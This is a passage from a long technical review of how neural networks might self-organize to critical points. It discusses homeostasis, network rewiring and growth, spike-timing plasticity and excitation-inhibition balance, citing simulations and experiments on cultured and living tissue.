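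They then simulated networks with these values and sampled 50 or 31 of the 10,000 model neurons to imitate the limited recordings. The avalanche sizes closely matched those from the animals, with a small discrepancy for the rat that they attributed to a regular rhythm in the hippocampus that the model lacks.

This is fairly good evidence that both areas behave like slightly subcritical branching processes, because the model was matched to the firing rates and autocorrelation times, not to the avalanche sizes. It provides little evidence about homeostasis, though, because the equation r = h/(1 − m) holds for any network of this kind with a steady rate, whatever keeps it steady. A network with fixed synapses and the same m would have fitted the recordings equally well.

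The estimated input also depends on the time step, which should equal the time one spike takes to cause the next, between 1 and 4 milliseconds in real neurons. For the cat, a 1-millisecond step implies that about 0.5% of spikes come from outside, and a 4-millisecond step about 2%. The value of m also changes, from 0.995 to 0.98, for the same recording. An autocorrelation time of 0.2 seconds contains 200 generations of spikes with the shorter step and 50 with the longer one, so each generation must lose more activity with the longer step. Values of m from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies use the same time step.

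An experiment on awake mice provides a check on the method. When researchers silenced the thalamus, activity in the visual cortex decayed with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. With a 4-millisecond step, the formula gives 72% as the share of activity that came from within the cortex. The researchers had also measured this share directly and found 72%, with an uncertainty of 6 percentage points.

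Zierenberg and colleagues consider this a validation of the formula. The match is impressive but depends on the time step they chose. A 1-millisecond step would have given 92%, and only steps between about 3 and 5 milliseconds give a result within the experimental uncertainty. If the same step applies to the cat, 2% is a better estimate of its input than 0.5%.

With the 4-millisecond step, autocorrelation times from macaque monkeys imply that the share of input falls from about 8% in lower areas of cortex to about 1% in higher ones. This seems plausible because lower areas are closer to the senses.

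All these estimates assume that input spikes arrive at random, independently of earlier ones. Real input can fluctuate slowly, and a network that follows it will fluctuate slowly too. *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics* (2025) shows a related problem in simple neural models, where slowly fluctuating input changed the scaling exponents that researchers use as signs of criticality. Coarser time steps had much the same effect. If slow input accounts for part of the cat's 0.2 seconds, its visual cortex receives more input and is further from criticality than the formula suggests.

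### Rules with the critical point built in

Other homeostatic rules do lead to the critical point, because their target can be met only there. *Self-organization using synaptic plasticity* (Gómez, Kappen and colleagues, 2008) derives one for a network in which every neuron drifts towards its firing threshold even without input from the others. When a neuron fires, the rule compares the input it has received from the network since its last spike with the amount needed to reach the threshold. The neuron's incoming synapses strengthen if that input was too small and weaken if it was too large. The input matches the amount needed when m is about 1.

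Gómez and colleagues ran 50 simulations with 500 neurons, starting from both sides of the critical point, and the network always settled close to it. Larger synaptic changes got it there faster, but here too they made it less steady afterwards. When the changes were ten times as large, the network fluctuated about ten times as much around its final state.

*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to artificial networks that pass signals through a series of layers. The networks had nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons and received images of handwritten digits. A local rule pushed each neuron's activity towards a level set by the images. The networks reached a branching parameter of 1 whether activity at first died out or grew from layer to layer.

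The result differs from Zierenberg and colleagues' because of where the input enters. Here it enters only at the first layer, so h is 0 for all the others. To be as active as the one before, each layer must pass on exactly as much activity as it receives. In cortex, where input can arrive throughout the network, a target firing rate does not guarantee this balance.

### Can stimulation stop bursting in cultures?

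Neurons grown in a dish tend to be nearly silent for long periods and then fire together in intense bursts, whereas the cortex of an awake animal is active all the time. The neurons are similar, and their average firing rates were also similar in the recordings that Zierenberg and colleagues compared. They think the activity differs because a culture receives almost no external input. Such input probably causes less than 0.1% of the culture's spikes.

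The simulated bursts resemble those in cultures, including the peak of very large avalanches, but the comparison is only qualitative. Once a network is bursting, its autocorrelation time depends on the speed of homeostasis and the number of connections, and can no longer be used to infer the input.

The theory can be tested by stimulating a culture so that every neuron fires about 0.01 extra spikes per second, or one every 100 seconds. If the stimulation lasts long enough for homeostasis to weaken the synapses, the bursts should disappear and the activity should come to resemble that of a living brain.

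Older experiments support the reverse of this prediction. Since the 1950s, researchers have cut the connections between small slabs of cortex and the rest of the brain in living animals. According to *The Physics of Living Neural Networks* (2010), the slabs typically start bursting within a few days, apparently because the neurons become more excitable and more strongly coupled. The delay suggests a slow process such as homeostasis, although the surgery also injures the tissue. Milder deprivation doesn't always have this effect. Blocking vision in rats at first made the visual cortex more subcritical.

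Experiments clearly show that stimulation can suppress bursts, but they have not established that homeostasis is the reason. In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, distributed electrical stimulation stopped all bursting for as long as it was applied. In *Modular architecture facilitates noise-driven control of synchrony in neuronal networks*, Yamamoto, Spitzner and colleagues (2023) grew rat neurons in four small connected squares and used light to trigger irregular firing in up to ten neurons in two of the squares. The median share of neurons taking part in a burst fell by 54% when the squares had few connections between them, by 21% when they had more, and by 25% when the neurons grew in a single large square.

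Strong bursting returned when the light was switched off. The stimulation had lasted only 10 minutes, which is probably too short for homeostasis to have much effect. Yamamoto and colleagues concluded from their simulations that the extra spikes keep the synapses short of transmitter, so bursts spread less easily between squares. This effect, called short-term depression, would suppress bursts even without homeostasis.

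Stimulation can also have the opposite effect. In *Optogenetic stimulation effectively enhances intrinsically generated network synchrony*, mild light stimulation made cultured hippocampal neurons burst more often and more synchronously. The prediction assumes the extra spikes occur independently in different neurons. Light that excites many neurons at once might instead help them fire together, which could explain the result.

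Adler, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) describe the closest thing to the proposed experiment in a conference abstract, *Chronic optogenetic stimulation has the potential to shape the collective activity*. They stimulated about 15 cultures with light at random times and places for a week, and compared them with about 15 unstimulated ones. In their preliminary results, the stimulated cultures had fewer bursts, and their neurons fired more randomly and with weaker correlations. The theory predicts this, and a week is long enough for homeostasis to act.

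However, synaptic depression would also reduce bursting while the light was on. Switching the light off should distinguish the two explanations. Synapses recover from depression within seconds, so if depression is the cause, the bursts should return almost immediately. If homeostasis has weakened the synapses, the bursts should not return for hours or days, while homeostasis strengthens them again. *A versatile interface for in-vitro neuronal networks provides patterned stimulation 24/7* (Adler, 2025) describes equipment that can stimulate cultures for months and record from them for days, so this experiment looks feasible.

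## Simulations in which connections rewire, grow or follow spike timing

In most of the models so far, plasticity changes how strong the connections are but not which neurons they join. A developing brain also forms new connections and removes old ones. In *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000) showed that adding and removing connections can by itself bring a network close to a critical point, three years before Beggs and Plenz reported neuronal avalanches.

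### Quiet nodes gain links and active nodes lose them

Each node in their network has one of two states, +1 or −1. Links run in one direction and carry the sender's state either unchanged or with its sign reversed. At every time step, each node adds up its inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The updates are not random, so the network eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same cycle forever.

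One update of the wiring has four steps:

1. Start the nodes in random states and run the network until it enters a repeating cycle.
2. Pick a node at random and check whether its state changes during the cycle.
3. If it never changes, give the node a new incoming link from a random sender. If it does change, remove one of its incoming links.
4. Reverse the sign of one randomly chosen link, and start again.

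Let K be the average number of incoming links per node. In a sparse network most nodes are frozen, meaning that they keep the same state throughout the cycle. In a dense network a change at one node spreads to many others, and few nodes are frozen. Because the rule picks nodes at random, the frozen fraction C is also the probability that the next update adds a link. Bornholdt and Rohlf found that in random networks it roughly follows the curve

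C = ½{1 − tanh[α(K − K₀)]}.

For 1,024 nodes, α is about 2.4 and K₀ is about 2.3. At K = 1.5, about 98% of the nodes are frozen, so nearly every update adds a link. At K = 3, only about 4% are frozen, so nearly every update removes one. Links are added and removed at equal rates at K₀, where half the nodes are frozen.

The curve gets steeper in larger networks, and K₀ moves towards 2. In an infinite network the curve would be a sudden step at K = 2, the critical point between a phase where activity freezes and one where it is chaotic. Since the balance always lies on the steep part of the curve, the rule takes a large network to the transition.

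In the simulations, networks of 1,024 nodes settled at a K of about 2.55 whether they started at 1.5 or 3. This is somewhat above K₀, perhaps because the rewired networks are no longer completely random. The excess over 2 shrinks slowly with the number of nodes N, roughly as 12.4/N^0.47, so a network would need about 28,000 nodes to get within 0.1 of the critical value.

Although no node has any information about K, each node's activity reflects the state of the whole network, because whether the node is frozen depends on signals that have passed through much of it. *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) gives this as the reason a purely local rule can have a global result, and says the mechanism should work under fairly general conditions.

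This transition differs from the one between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself, because a node in state −1 influences its neighbours as much as a node in state +1. The network is therefore never silent and has no visible avalanches, so Rybarsch and Bornholdt (2014), in *Avalanches in Self-Organized Critical Neural Networks*, replaced the two states with on and off. They also changed the rewiring rule, building on the earlier use of correlations between nodes in *Self-organized critical neural networks*. Every so often, their simulation adds or removes one incoming link at a random node, and keeps the change only if the node's activity becomes more correlated with its inputs.

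The branching parameter settled close to 1 whether the network started with no links or too many. By then there was about one incoming link per node, and almost all links were activating. This fits a branching parameter near 1, because an active node in such a network switches on one other node on average. Rybarsch and Bornholdt took their avalanche statistics from snapshots of the network when the branching parameter was close to 1, so the evidence that the network tuned itself comes from how the parameter changed over time, not from the avalanches.

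Landmann, Baumgarten and Bornholdt (2020), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks from activity-based rewiring*, obtained power-law avalanches with another local rule, in the presence of noise and without tuning any parameter. They suggest that real networks may use a similar rule early in development. Zeraati and colleagues consider rewiring rules of this general kind less biologically plausible than models in which neurons grow.

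### Neurons that grow until they fire often enough

Young neurons tend to extend their branches when they are quiet and retract them when they are very active. *Growing Critical* (Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model of this, with 100 excitatory neurons scattered over a square. Each neuron's branches fill a disk around it, and two neurons connect with a strength proportional to the overlap of their disks. In the main simulation, a disk's radius grows every second by a millionth of the square's width, and each spike shrinks it by half that amount. A neuron that fires twice a second therefore stays the same size, which makes 2 Hz the target rate r*.

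At first the disks barely overlap, and the neurons fire only spontaneously, about once every 100 seconds. The neurons grow, connect and begin to excite one another, sometimes overshooting, until all of them fire at the target rate r*. As in Zierenberg and colleagues' model, m is then 1 − h/r*, with spontaneous firing as the input h.

A spontaneous rate of 0.01 Hz and a target of 2 Hz give m = 0.995. The average avalanche then has 200 spikes, and avalanche sizes follow a power law up to a cut-off near 80,000 spikes. Lowering the target to 0.04 Hz reduces m to 0.75, the average avalanche to 4 spikes and the cut-off to about 27. Kalle Kossio and colleagues call the first network near-critical and the second subcritical, though strictly speaking both are subcritical. Statistical tests on the simulated avalanches ruled out a pure power law even for the first network.

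The target doesn't need fine-tuning, though. Doubling it to 4 Hz or halving it to 1 Hz only moves m to 0.9975 or 0.99. The number of neurons and the strength of a given overlap don't affect the final m, because the disks grow until they have compensated. When the researchers stopped all growth in the finished network, the avalanche statistics stayed the same, so the model passes the switch-off test that networks with synaptic depression fail.

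Measurements from young tissue suggest that spontaneous firing is rare enough. In starburst amacrine cells, a type of neuron in the retina, the firing rate of isolated cells fell from about 0.0013 Hz to 0.0001 Hz between the second and sixth days after birth, while connected cells kept firing at about 0.013 Hz. If 0.013 Hz is their target rate, the formula gives a rise in m from 0.9 to 0.99. Kalle Kossio and colleagues used the growth in firing of cultured neurons between days 4 and 30 to estimate that m ends up above 0.94. These values are the model's predictions for such tissue and don't show that the tissue is near a critical point.

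The formula also requires every spike to have the same effect, however busy the network is. Real neurons don't meet this requirement because they can't fire again immediately after a spike. With a pause of 10 milliseconds, small and medium avalanches in the simulation looked much as before, but there were too many large ones, followed by a steep drop at still larger sizes. With a pause of 40 milliseconds, little of the original distribution remained, although the neurons still reached their target rate.

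A more detailed growth model shows more clearly that a steady firing rate does not guarantee criticality. In *Self-Organized Criticality in Developing Neuronal Networks*, Tetzlaff, Okujeni and colleagues (2010) gave each neuron one field for its axon and another for its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When a neuron is too quiet, its dendrites grow, and when it is too active, its axon grows. Partway through development, 20% of the neurons become inhibitory, to imitate a change in young brains.

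The neurons always ended up with the same average firing rate, but their avalanches depended on the strength of inhibition. Without inhibition, the network was slightly supercritical. It was critical when inhibitory synapses were as strong as excitatory ones, and subcritical when inhibitory synapses were stronger. After a sudden change in inhibition, the firing rate recovered completely, but the avalanche sizes recovered only partly.

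Tetzlaff and colleagues compared the model with 20 cultures of cortical neurons, recorded at ages from 13 to 95 days. The avalanche sizes began to approach a power law at about 19 days. Large avalanches were too common at about 22 days and too rare at 36, and at 58 days the sizes fitted a power law well. Few cultures provided the whole sequence, and more than a third of the cultures were recorded only once. The model went through the same stages, but Tetzlaff and colleagues had to weaken the inhibition themselves to move it from the subcritical stage to the critical one. They infer that inhibition in the cultures also becomes too strong at first and then declines, but they had no data to check this.

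### Learning from the order of spikes

STDP has no target rate, so it is less obvious why it should lead to a critical point. In one common form, a synapse of strength w changes by

Δw = A(w_max − w)e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fired first,
Δw = −Awe^(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fired first,

where Δt is the time between the two spikes. Suppose that A = 0.05, τ = 20 milliseconds and the maximum strength w_max is 0.6. A synapse of strength 0.3 then gains about 0.009 if the receiver fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, and loses the same amount if the order is reversed. The closer a synapse is to its maximum, the less it can gain.

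Rubinov, Sporns and colleagues (2011), in *Neurobiologically Realistic Determinants of Self-Organized Criticality in Networks of Spiking Neurons*, applied such a rule to 128 densely connected modules of 100 neurons each. They counted a module as active when unusually many of its neurons fired at once, and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of active modules. The network was subcritical with no connections between modules and supercritical with many. Avalanche sizes and durations both followed power laws only in a narrow range between these extremes.

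The range became much wider when the modules formed larger groups, nested over seven levels, with relatively few long-range connections. Cortex has a similar structure, so the choice was not arbitrary, but Rubinov and colleagues chose the wiring themselves, and STDP could change only connection strengths. The network also needed weak external input and, at its original size, synapses that learned much faster than real ones. When they doubled the network's size, they could halve the learning rate.

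When they froze the synapses, the neurons fired as often as before but rarely together, and the network became strongly subcritical. Random changes to the synapses that preserved the overall distribution of strengths didn't prevent this. STDP had been strengthening the synapses within a module during its bursts and weakening them in between, and the bursts depended on these continual changes. So the critical state in this model lasts only while the plasticity is running, even though STDP can store lasting changes. Zeraati and colleagues add that someone should also check the avalanches of individual neurons, because the power laws here describe whole modules.

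Khoshkhou and Montakhab (2019), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity With Axonal Delay Tunes Networks of Izhikevich Neurons*, accounted for the time a spike takes to travel along the axon. If this delay is 10 milliseconds and the receiver fires 5 milliseconds after the sender, the sender's spike hasn't arrived yet and can't have made the receiver fire. Ordinary STDP would strengthen the synapse anyway. Khoshkhou and Montakhab shifted the rule by the length of the delay, so the synapse weakens instead. This weakens connections between neurons that fire almost simultaneously, which limits synchrony.

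The synchrony measure ranged from 0.5 (none) to 1 (complete). In networks of 500 neurons, synchrony reached the same final level whatever the initial strength of the synapses. With only excitatory neurons, this level was 0.88 without a delay and 0.509 with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. With 20% inhibitory neurons, the corresponding levels were 0.75 and 0.503. So at 10 milliseconds the networks were on the edge of synchronization, and their avalanche sizes and durations roughly followed power laws. The networks were synchronized at shorter delays and asynchronous at longer ones.

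Khoshkhou and Montakhab chose a realistic delay of 10 milliseconds, but the network could not adjust it. STDP brought the average strength of the excitatory synapses to about 0.3, half the maximum, with or without the delay, so the delay determined whether the network was critical at that strength. The avalanches are also weaker evidence of criticality because, as Zeraati and colleagues point out, the threshold used to define them may have produced the measured exponents.

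Zeraati and colleagues conclude that STDP alone might not be sufficient for self-organized criticality. Both models support this, since each has a second ingredient that determines whether activity is subcritical, critical or supercritical, but they don't prove it, because another form of STDP might do better. A more general reason for doubt is that the order of two spikes is weak evidence of whether activity in the whole network is growing or dying out. In *Synaptic Plasticity Enables Adaptive Self-Tuning Critical Networks*, Stepp, Plenz and Srinivasa (2015) brought a network of 10,000 neurons to criticality by combining short- and long-term plasticity. This fits the view that STDP needs another mechanism, although the success of a combination doesn't show that either part would fail alone.

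### Adding noise and plastic inhibition

In *Noise and spike-time-dependent plasticity drive self-organized criticality in spiking neural network*, Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi simulate a network whose connections all start at zero strength and grow through STDP. Noise makes each neuron fire about 0.4 times a second. Excitatory synapses follow a standard STDP rule, while inhibitory synapses strengthen when two neurons fire close together, in either order.

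In Ikeda and colleagues' simulation, the neurons at first fire independently and avalanches are small. Excitatory synapses gradually strengthen, and by 6 hours of simulated time the network is supercritical, with synchronized bursts. Because many neurons fire close together in these bursts, the inhibitory synapses now grow quickly and restrain the activity. At 72 hours avalanche sizes follow a power law. Unlike Tetzlaff and colleagues, who set the inhibition separately for each stage, Ikeda and colleagues used the same parameters throughout. But their simulation doesn't reproduce the subcritical stage that Tetzlaff and colleagues saw in cultures at about 36 days.

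Whether the network reaches the critical state depends on how strongly each learning rule weakens synapses relative to strengthening them. A ratio of 1.00 for excitatory synapses and 1.15 for inhibitory ones leads to the critical state. If both ratios are 1.00, the network stays supercritical, and if both are 1.2, it becomes subcritical. Too little noise also tends to make it subcritical, while too much causes abnormal bursts and firing rates of up to 100 Hz. Modellers don't have to set the synaptic strengths, but they do have to choose the learning rule and noise level with some care.

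The critical state survived when Ikeda and colleagues disabled STDP, so it depended less on continued STDP than the one in Rubinov and colleagues' network. But the synapses in Ikeda and colleagues' network also have short-term depression, which may have continued to stabilize the activity.

The network can also recover from a disturbance. In *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (2025), the same three researchers stimulated a network of 100 neurons with four patterns, 900 times each, over an hour. This disrupted the critical state, and spontaneous activity restored it within 2 hours. They saw a similar disruption and recovery in cultured neurons. The simulation is good evidence that, for suitable parameters, the network returns to the critical state by itself.

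### Staying critical while the network changes

A single number such as K or m can describe how close a network is to its critical point, but many different networks can share the same critical value. Hesse and Gross's model, for example, is critical with 10 links per node that each pass on activity with a probability of 0.1, and also with 100 links and a probability of 0.01. On a plot of probability against number of links, the critical states form a curve. With three adjustable parameters they would form a surface, and with millions of synapses a surface of very many dimensions.

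Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki showed in *Critical Drift in a Neuro-Inspired Adaptive Network* (2022) that a network can move along such a surface. They simulated 100,000 nodes with a rule much like Bornholdt and Rohlf's. Firing nodes lost incoming links, and new links appeared between random nodes. Spontaneous firing was extremely rare. In a random network with fixed links, activity begins to sustain itself at an average of about 2.2 links per node.

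The leading eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix tracked its excitability by measuring how much activity multiplies as it passes repeatedly along the links. This eigenvalue soon settled near its critical value and stayed there. The average number of links kept rising long afterwards and levelled off clearly above 2.2.

This happens because the rule removes links from nodes that fire often rather than at random, so the links it removes tend to carry a lot of activity. Losing one of these reduces excitability more than an average new link increases it, so the network needs more than one new link to make up for each loss. The drift slows as the busiest links disappear.

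Sormunen and colleagues checked that the network was critical throughout the drift. They stopped the rewiring at several moments, made copies with slightly more or fewer links, and recorded the largest avalanches that eventually ended. The size of these avalanches should peak at the critical point. The unaltered network was always at or very near this peak, even as the peak moved to higher numbers of links.

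This makes it harder to judge from a network's structure whether it is critical. The same average number of links can make one network supercritical and another critical, and a network's connectivity can change over time without the network leaving the critical state. In this model the drift eventually ends, but Sormunen and colleagues expect that changing input or a second kind of plasticity could keep the drift going in a real network.

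### Two critical points at once

A network with two kinds of phase transition has a critical surface for each, and the two surfaces may cross. A network drifting along one surface could then reach the other. *Self-organization to multicriticality* (Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki, 2025) demonstrated this for the first time, using 50 coupled units that are loosely based on neurons but don't send spikes. The units start to oscillate at one transition and settle at different values at the other, forming a pattern across the network.

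There is a separate rule for each transition, and both use only what a unit can detect about itself and its neighbours:

- **Oscillation:** Each unit slowly strengthens the stronger half of its links, and weakens them if it starts to oscillate.
- **Patterns:** Each unit slowly weakens the weaker half of its links, and strengthens them if its average value differs too much from its neighbours'.

The network began on the supercritical side of both transitions. It first reached the onset of oscillation, then stayed there while it drifted to the onset of pattern formation. Its connections kept changing after it reached both. Tests on frozen copies with slightly altered connections confirmed that it was at both transitions at once.

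The two rules can bring a network to both transitions because they act mainly on different parts of it. Well-connected units usually start oscillating first, while poorly connected ones are usually the first to differ from their neighbours. In some networks this separation was too weak, and they did not reach both transitions during the simulation. The network also had to start supercritical with respect to both transitions, and the researchers chose the properties of the units so that both transitions would exist. Each rule also has its own transition built in, since one responds directly to oscillations and the other to differences between neighbours.

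For brains, the more interesting pair of transitions would be the onset of sustained activity and the onset of synchrony. Kalle Kossio and colleagues' network approaches the first, and Khoshkhou and Montakhab's approaches the second. Sormunen and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a network could drift to both, but their model of oscillation and patterns does not settle whether this can happen.

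## Simulations that balance excitation and inhibition

Cortical neurons fire irregularly and almost independently of one another, even if the cortex is near the onset of synchrony. Stepp and colleagues found only weak correlations between the spikes of pairs of neurons in two awake monkeys whose cortex produced avalanches. The irregular firing suggests that excitation and inhibition nearly cancel out, while the avalanches suggest that neurons strongly influence one another.

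### How irregular neurons can form avalanches

Ehsani and Jost (2022), in *Self-organized criticality in a mesoscopic model of excitatory-inhibitory neuronal populations*, explain why inhibition has to cancel most of the excitation. A typical cortical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, and 10 to 20 excitatory spikes arriving together are enough to make it fire. If the neurons connected to it each fire once a second, it receives about 20 to 200 spikes in the 20 milliseconds over which it adds up its input. Without inhibition, it would fire rapidly and regularly. Inhibition usually keeps its voltage below the firing threshold, so it fires only when excitation happens to be unusually strong or inhibition unusually weak. Neuroscientists call this excitation-inhibition balance.

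The traditional theory of balanced networks assumes that synapses act instantaneously. It predicts that neurons fire with almost no correlation and that the total firing rate is nearly constant, which rules out avalanches. Liang, Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcation in Mean Field Explains Critical Avalanches*, modeled synapses whose effects last for a realistic time. In their network of 10,000 neurons, the effect of an excitatory spike decays in about 2 milliseconds, and they varied the decay time of inhibition from 1 to 4.5 milliseconds.

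At 1 millisecond, inhibition cancels excitation almost immediately and the neurons fire independently. At 3.5 milliseconds, inhibition lags slightly behind, so excitation has time to spread and a group of neurons fires together before inhibition quiets the network. This cycle repeats, so the network oscillates.

Only about 10% of the neurons join each burst, and the selection is different each time, so individual neurons fire irregularly. A common measure of irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes divided by their mean, which is 0 for a regular neuron and 1 for a completely random one. If bursts came at regular intervals and a neuron joined each one with a probability of 0.1, its value would be √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95. In the simulations, the average was around 1.

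A network can also fluctuate strongly as a whole even if the correlation between any two of its neurons is very weak. If every pair among N similar neurons has a correlation of c, their total activity has 1 + (N − 1)c times the variance it would have if they were independent. With 10,000 neurons and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 100 times as large, so the fluctuations are about 10 times as large.

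Avalanche sizes were closest to a power law when inhibition decayed in about 3 milliseconds, the value at which Liang and colleagues' theory predicts that oscillation begins. At this decay time, the exponents for size, duration and growth also approximately satisfied the scaling relation expected at criticality. Large avalanches were too rare when inhibition decayed faster and too common when it decayed more slowly. The network has no plasticity, and the researchers set the decay time by hand, so the model explains how irregular firing and critical avalanches can coexist but not how a network would reach this point.

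Liang and colleagues also analysed the active periods in 25 recordings of cultured mouse cortex. Sizes and durations both followed power laws in nine recordings, and in seven of those the exponents satisfied the expected scaling relation to within 0.1. Neurons in these seven cultures had irregularity scores of about 1 to 1.5. Real tissue can therefore combine irregular firing with power-law activity, though most of the recordings did not pass the power-law tests.

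### Two kinds of critical point

The critical point in this model is a Hopf bifurcation, where steady activity gives way to an oscillation that grows gradually from zero. Levina and colleagues' networks with synaptic depression and Zierenberg and colleagues' homeostatic networks have a different critical point, the onset of self-sustaining activity. Neurons fire on both sides of a Hopf bifurcation, but they fire together only on the oscillating side. The ratio of activity in successive time bins, used to estimate the branching parameter, averages about 1 on both sides, so it is little help in locating the bifurcation.

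The exponents may be more useful. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, the size exponent a and the duration exponent b changed with the strength of the external input but stayed close to the line b = 1.21a − 0.154. For the seven cultures, the line was b = 1.36a − 0.37. At a = 1.5, the formula g = (b − 1)/(a − 1) gives a growth exponent of about 1.3 in both cases, well below the value of 2 for a branching process. This is some evidence that the cultures were near the onset of synchrony, but it isn't strong, because recording only some of the neurons also distorts the exponents.

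Recordings from anaesthetized rats also support this conclusion. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that their exponents were consistent with one another at a moderate level of synchrony, and that the critical point was not between low and high activity, where the original hypothesis had predicted it would be.

The kind of critical point could also affect what a network can do. A critical branching network is very sensitive to weak signals, but its responses to the same signal vary greatly. In *Critical Avalanches in Excitation-Inhibition Balanced Networks Reconcile Response Reliability with Sensitivity*, Yang, Liang and Zhou (2025) found that a balanced network was most sensitive and most reliable at its critical point. They attribute this partly to differences in the inhibitory connections that neurons receive.

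### Inhibition that adjusts itself

In 2011, Tim Vogels and four colleagues proposed a rule by which inhibitory synapses could produce balance on their own. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, applied it to a network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron has a trace x, a running record of its recent spikes, which rises by 1 whenever the neuron fires and then decays with a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. The strength W of a synapse from an inhibitory neuron to an excitatory one changes by

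ΔW = η(x_E − r₀) when the inhibitory neuron fires,
ΔW = ηx_I when the excitatory neuron fires,

where x_E and x_I are the traces of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, η is the learning rate and r₀ is a constant. Spikes that occur close together strengthen the synapse, whichever neuron fires first. An inhibitory spike with no excitatory spike near it weakens the synapse.

This gives each excitatory neuron a target rate. Suppose that the two neurons fire independently at rates r_E and r_I. Their traces then average r_Eτ and r_Iτ, and W changes at an average rate of

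ηr_I(2r_Eτ − r₀).

The change is zero when r_E = r₀/(2τ), which is 15 Hz with Yang and colleagues' r₀ of 0.6. Inhibition strengthens when the excitatory neuron fires faster than this, slowing it down, and weakens when it fires more slowly. Since excitation alone would drive the neuron well above its target, inhibition ends up cancelling most of the excitation.

A balanced network is not necessarily critical, though, because neurons can fire 15 times a second either independently or in synchronized bursts. In Liang and colleagues' theory, synaptic decay time doesn't affect the steady firing rate, but it determines whether steady firing is stable or turns into oscillation. A network can therefore reach its target rate on either side of the critical point.

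Yang and colleagues' network settled into the same state however strong its inhibitory synapses were at the start, but avalanche durations fitted a power law best when inhibition decayed in about 6 milliseconds. The neurons fired asynchronously when inhibition decayed faster than this, and together when it decayed more slowly. Firing together strengthened inhibition so much that the network briefly fell silent, until background input made the neurons fire again and inhibition weakened.

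Yang and colleagues describe the network as self-organized. That description fits the strength of inhibition, which the network adjusts itself, but not the decay time, which they chose. The right decay time also differs between models. It is 6 milliseconds in this network and 3 in Liang and colleagues' network, so a brain would need some way of finding its own.

At 6 milliseconds, the inhibitory synapses also changed least over time, and a single decoder identified stimuli most accurately from the network's responses at different times. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rule's changes with random changes of the same typical sizes, the network became slightly subcritical, and the DCC rose from 0.040 to 0.072.

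Balance may be necessary for criticality, even if it is not enough. In *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality* (2009), changing the ratio of excitation to inhibition moved cultured slices of cortex away from the critical state.

### A network that keeps itself active

Stepp and colleagues combined plastic inhibition with STDP at excitatory synapses and short-term plasticity at all synapses. Their network has 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, with a 1% chance of a connection from any neuron to any other. They stimulated 20 neurons for 15 milliseconds and then simulated the network for 900 seconds. It received no further input and its equations contain no randomness, yet the neurons kept firing irregularly, about 32 times a second on average.

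Within a second, excitation and inhibition were balanced and the branching parameter was fluctuating around 1. The avalanche size exponent was still about 2.5 at 20 seconds, and it came close to 3/2 only after 200 to 300 seconds.

Stepp and colleagues then tested whether the network could recover from disturbances. At 300, 400 and 500 seconds, they applied ten half-second pulses of rapid spikes to some of the excitatory neurons. The pulses made the network supercritical, with too many large avalanches, but by 600 seconds the size exponent was back to 1.56. The synapses did not return to their earlier strengths, although the inhibitory ones came closer than the excitatory ones, so different synaptic strengths produced similar avalanche statistics.

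Stepp and colleagues also tested a much smaller disturbance by adding a single spike to a copy of the simulation. The two versions diverged exponentially, and after about 40 milliseconds their spike patterns were about as different as two random ones.

In another run, they switched off inhibitory plasticity at 300 seconds. The currents stayed balanced and the branching parameter stayed near 1, but the power law disappeared and very large avalanches became too common. This is the clearest evidence in these simulations that balance and criticality are different. It also means the network fails the switch-off test.

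There are reasons for caution in calling the network critical. Its activity never stops, so avalanches have no natural beginning. Stepp and colleagues followed a random eighth of the neurons and counted a new avalanche whenever one of them fired without recent input from another neuron in the sample. The exponent varied with the choice of neurons, averaging 1.62 over 500 samples taken between 500 and 600 seconds.

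It is also unclear which critical point the network would be near. An exponent of 3/2 suggests the onset of activity, but a network at that point should be almost silent without input, and this one is very active. *The excitatory-inhibitory branching process* (Corral López, Buendía and Muñoz, 2022) shows that adding inhibition to a branching process creates a phase of asynchronous activity between silence and saturation. Stepp and colleagues' network might be in such a phase, which would also give a branching parameter near 1.

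The self-tuning also depended on a search through eight parameters, including synaptic decay times and the balance between strengthening and weakening in STDP. Stepp and colleagues searched for networks with low firing rates and kept those that passed their tests of criticality. These networks then adjusted their own synapses, even with 1% noise in the parameters, but the result shows only that some networks with these forms of plasticity tune themselves.

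### Where two transitions meet

Ehsani and Jost simulated a network of 20,000 excitatory and 5,000 inhibitory neurons and worked out mathematically that the critical point it approaches is a Bogdanov-Takens point. This is where two lines meet on a map with the external input on one axis and the strength of the synapses between excitatory neurons on the other. One line marks the onset of oscillation. The other marks the onset of bistability, beyond which the network can stay in either of two states, such as quiet and active.

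To see what is special about this point, consider a small disturbance to the firing rates of the two populations. It grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where λ is a solution of

λ² − Tλ + D = 0.

T and D are the trace and determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix that describes how each population's rate affects itself and the other. If T = 0 and D is positive, the disturbance oscillates without growing or fading, which marks the onset of oscillation. If D = 0, one solution is λ = 0, so nothing pulls the rates back after a disturbance in one direction, which marks the onset of bistability. Both T and D are zero at the Bogdanov-Takens point. Near this point, random fluctuations easily push the network out of its quiet state, and activity rises and falls in avalanches of widely varying size.

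STDP can bring both quantities close to zero. Ehsani and Jost assume that, overall, the rule weakens excitatory synapses and strengthens inhibitory ones. They calculated that the synapses then settle where the product of the two populations' effects on themselves roughly equals the product of their effects on each other. This makes D small, and a second relation between the synaptic strengths makes T small.

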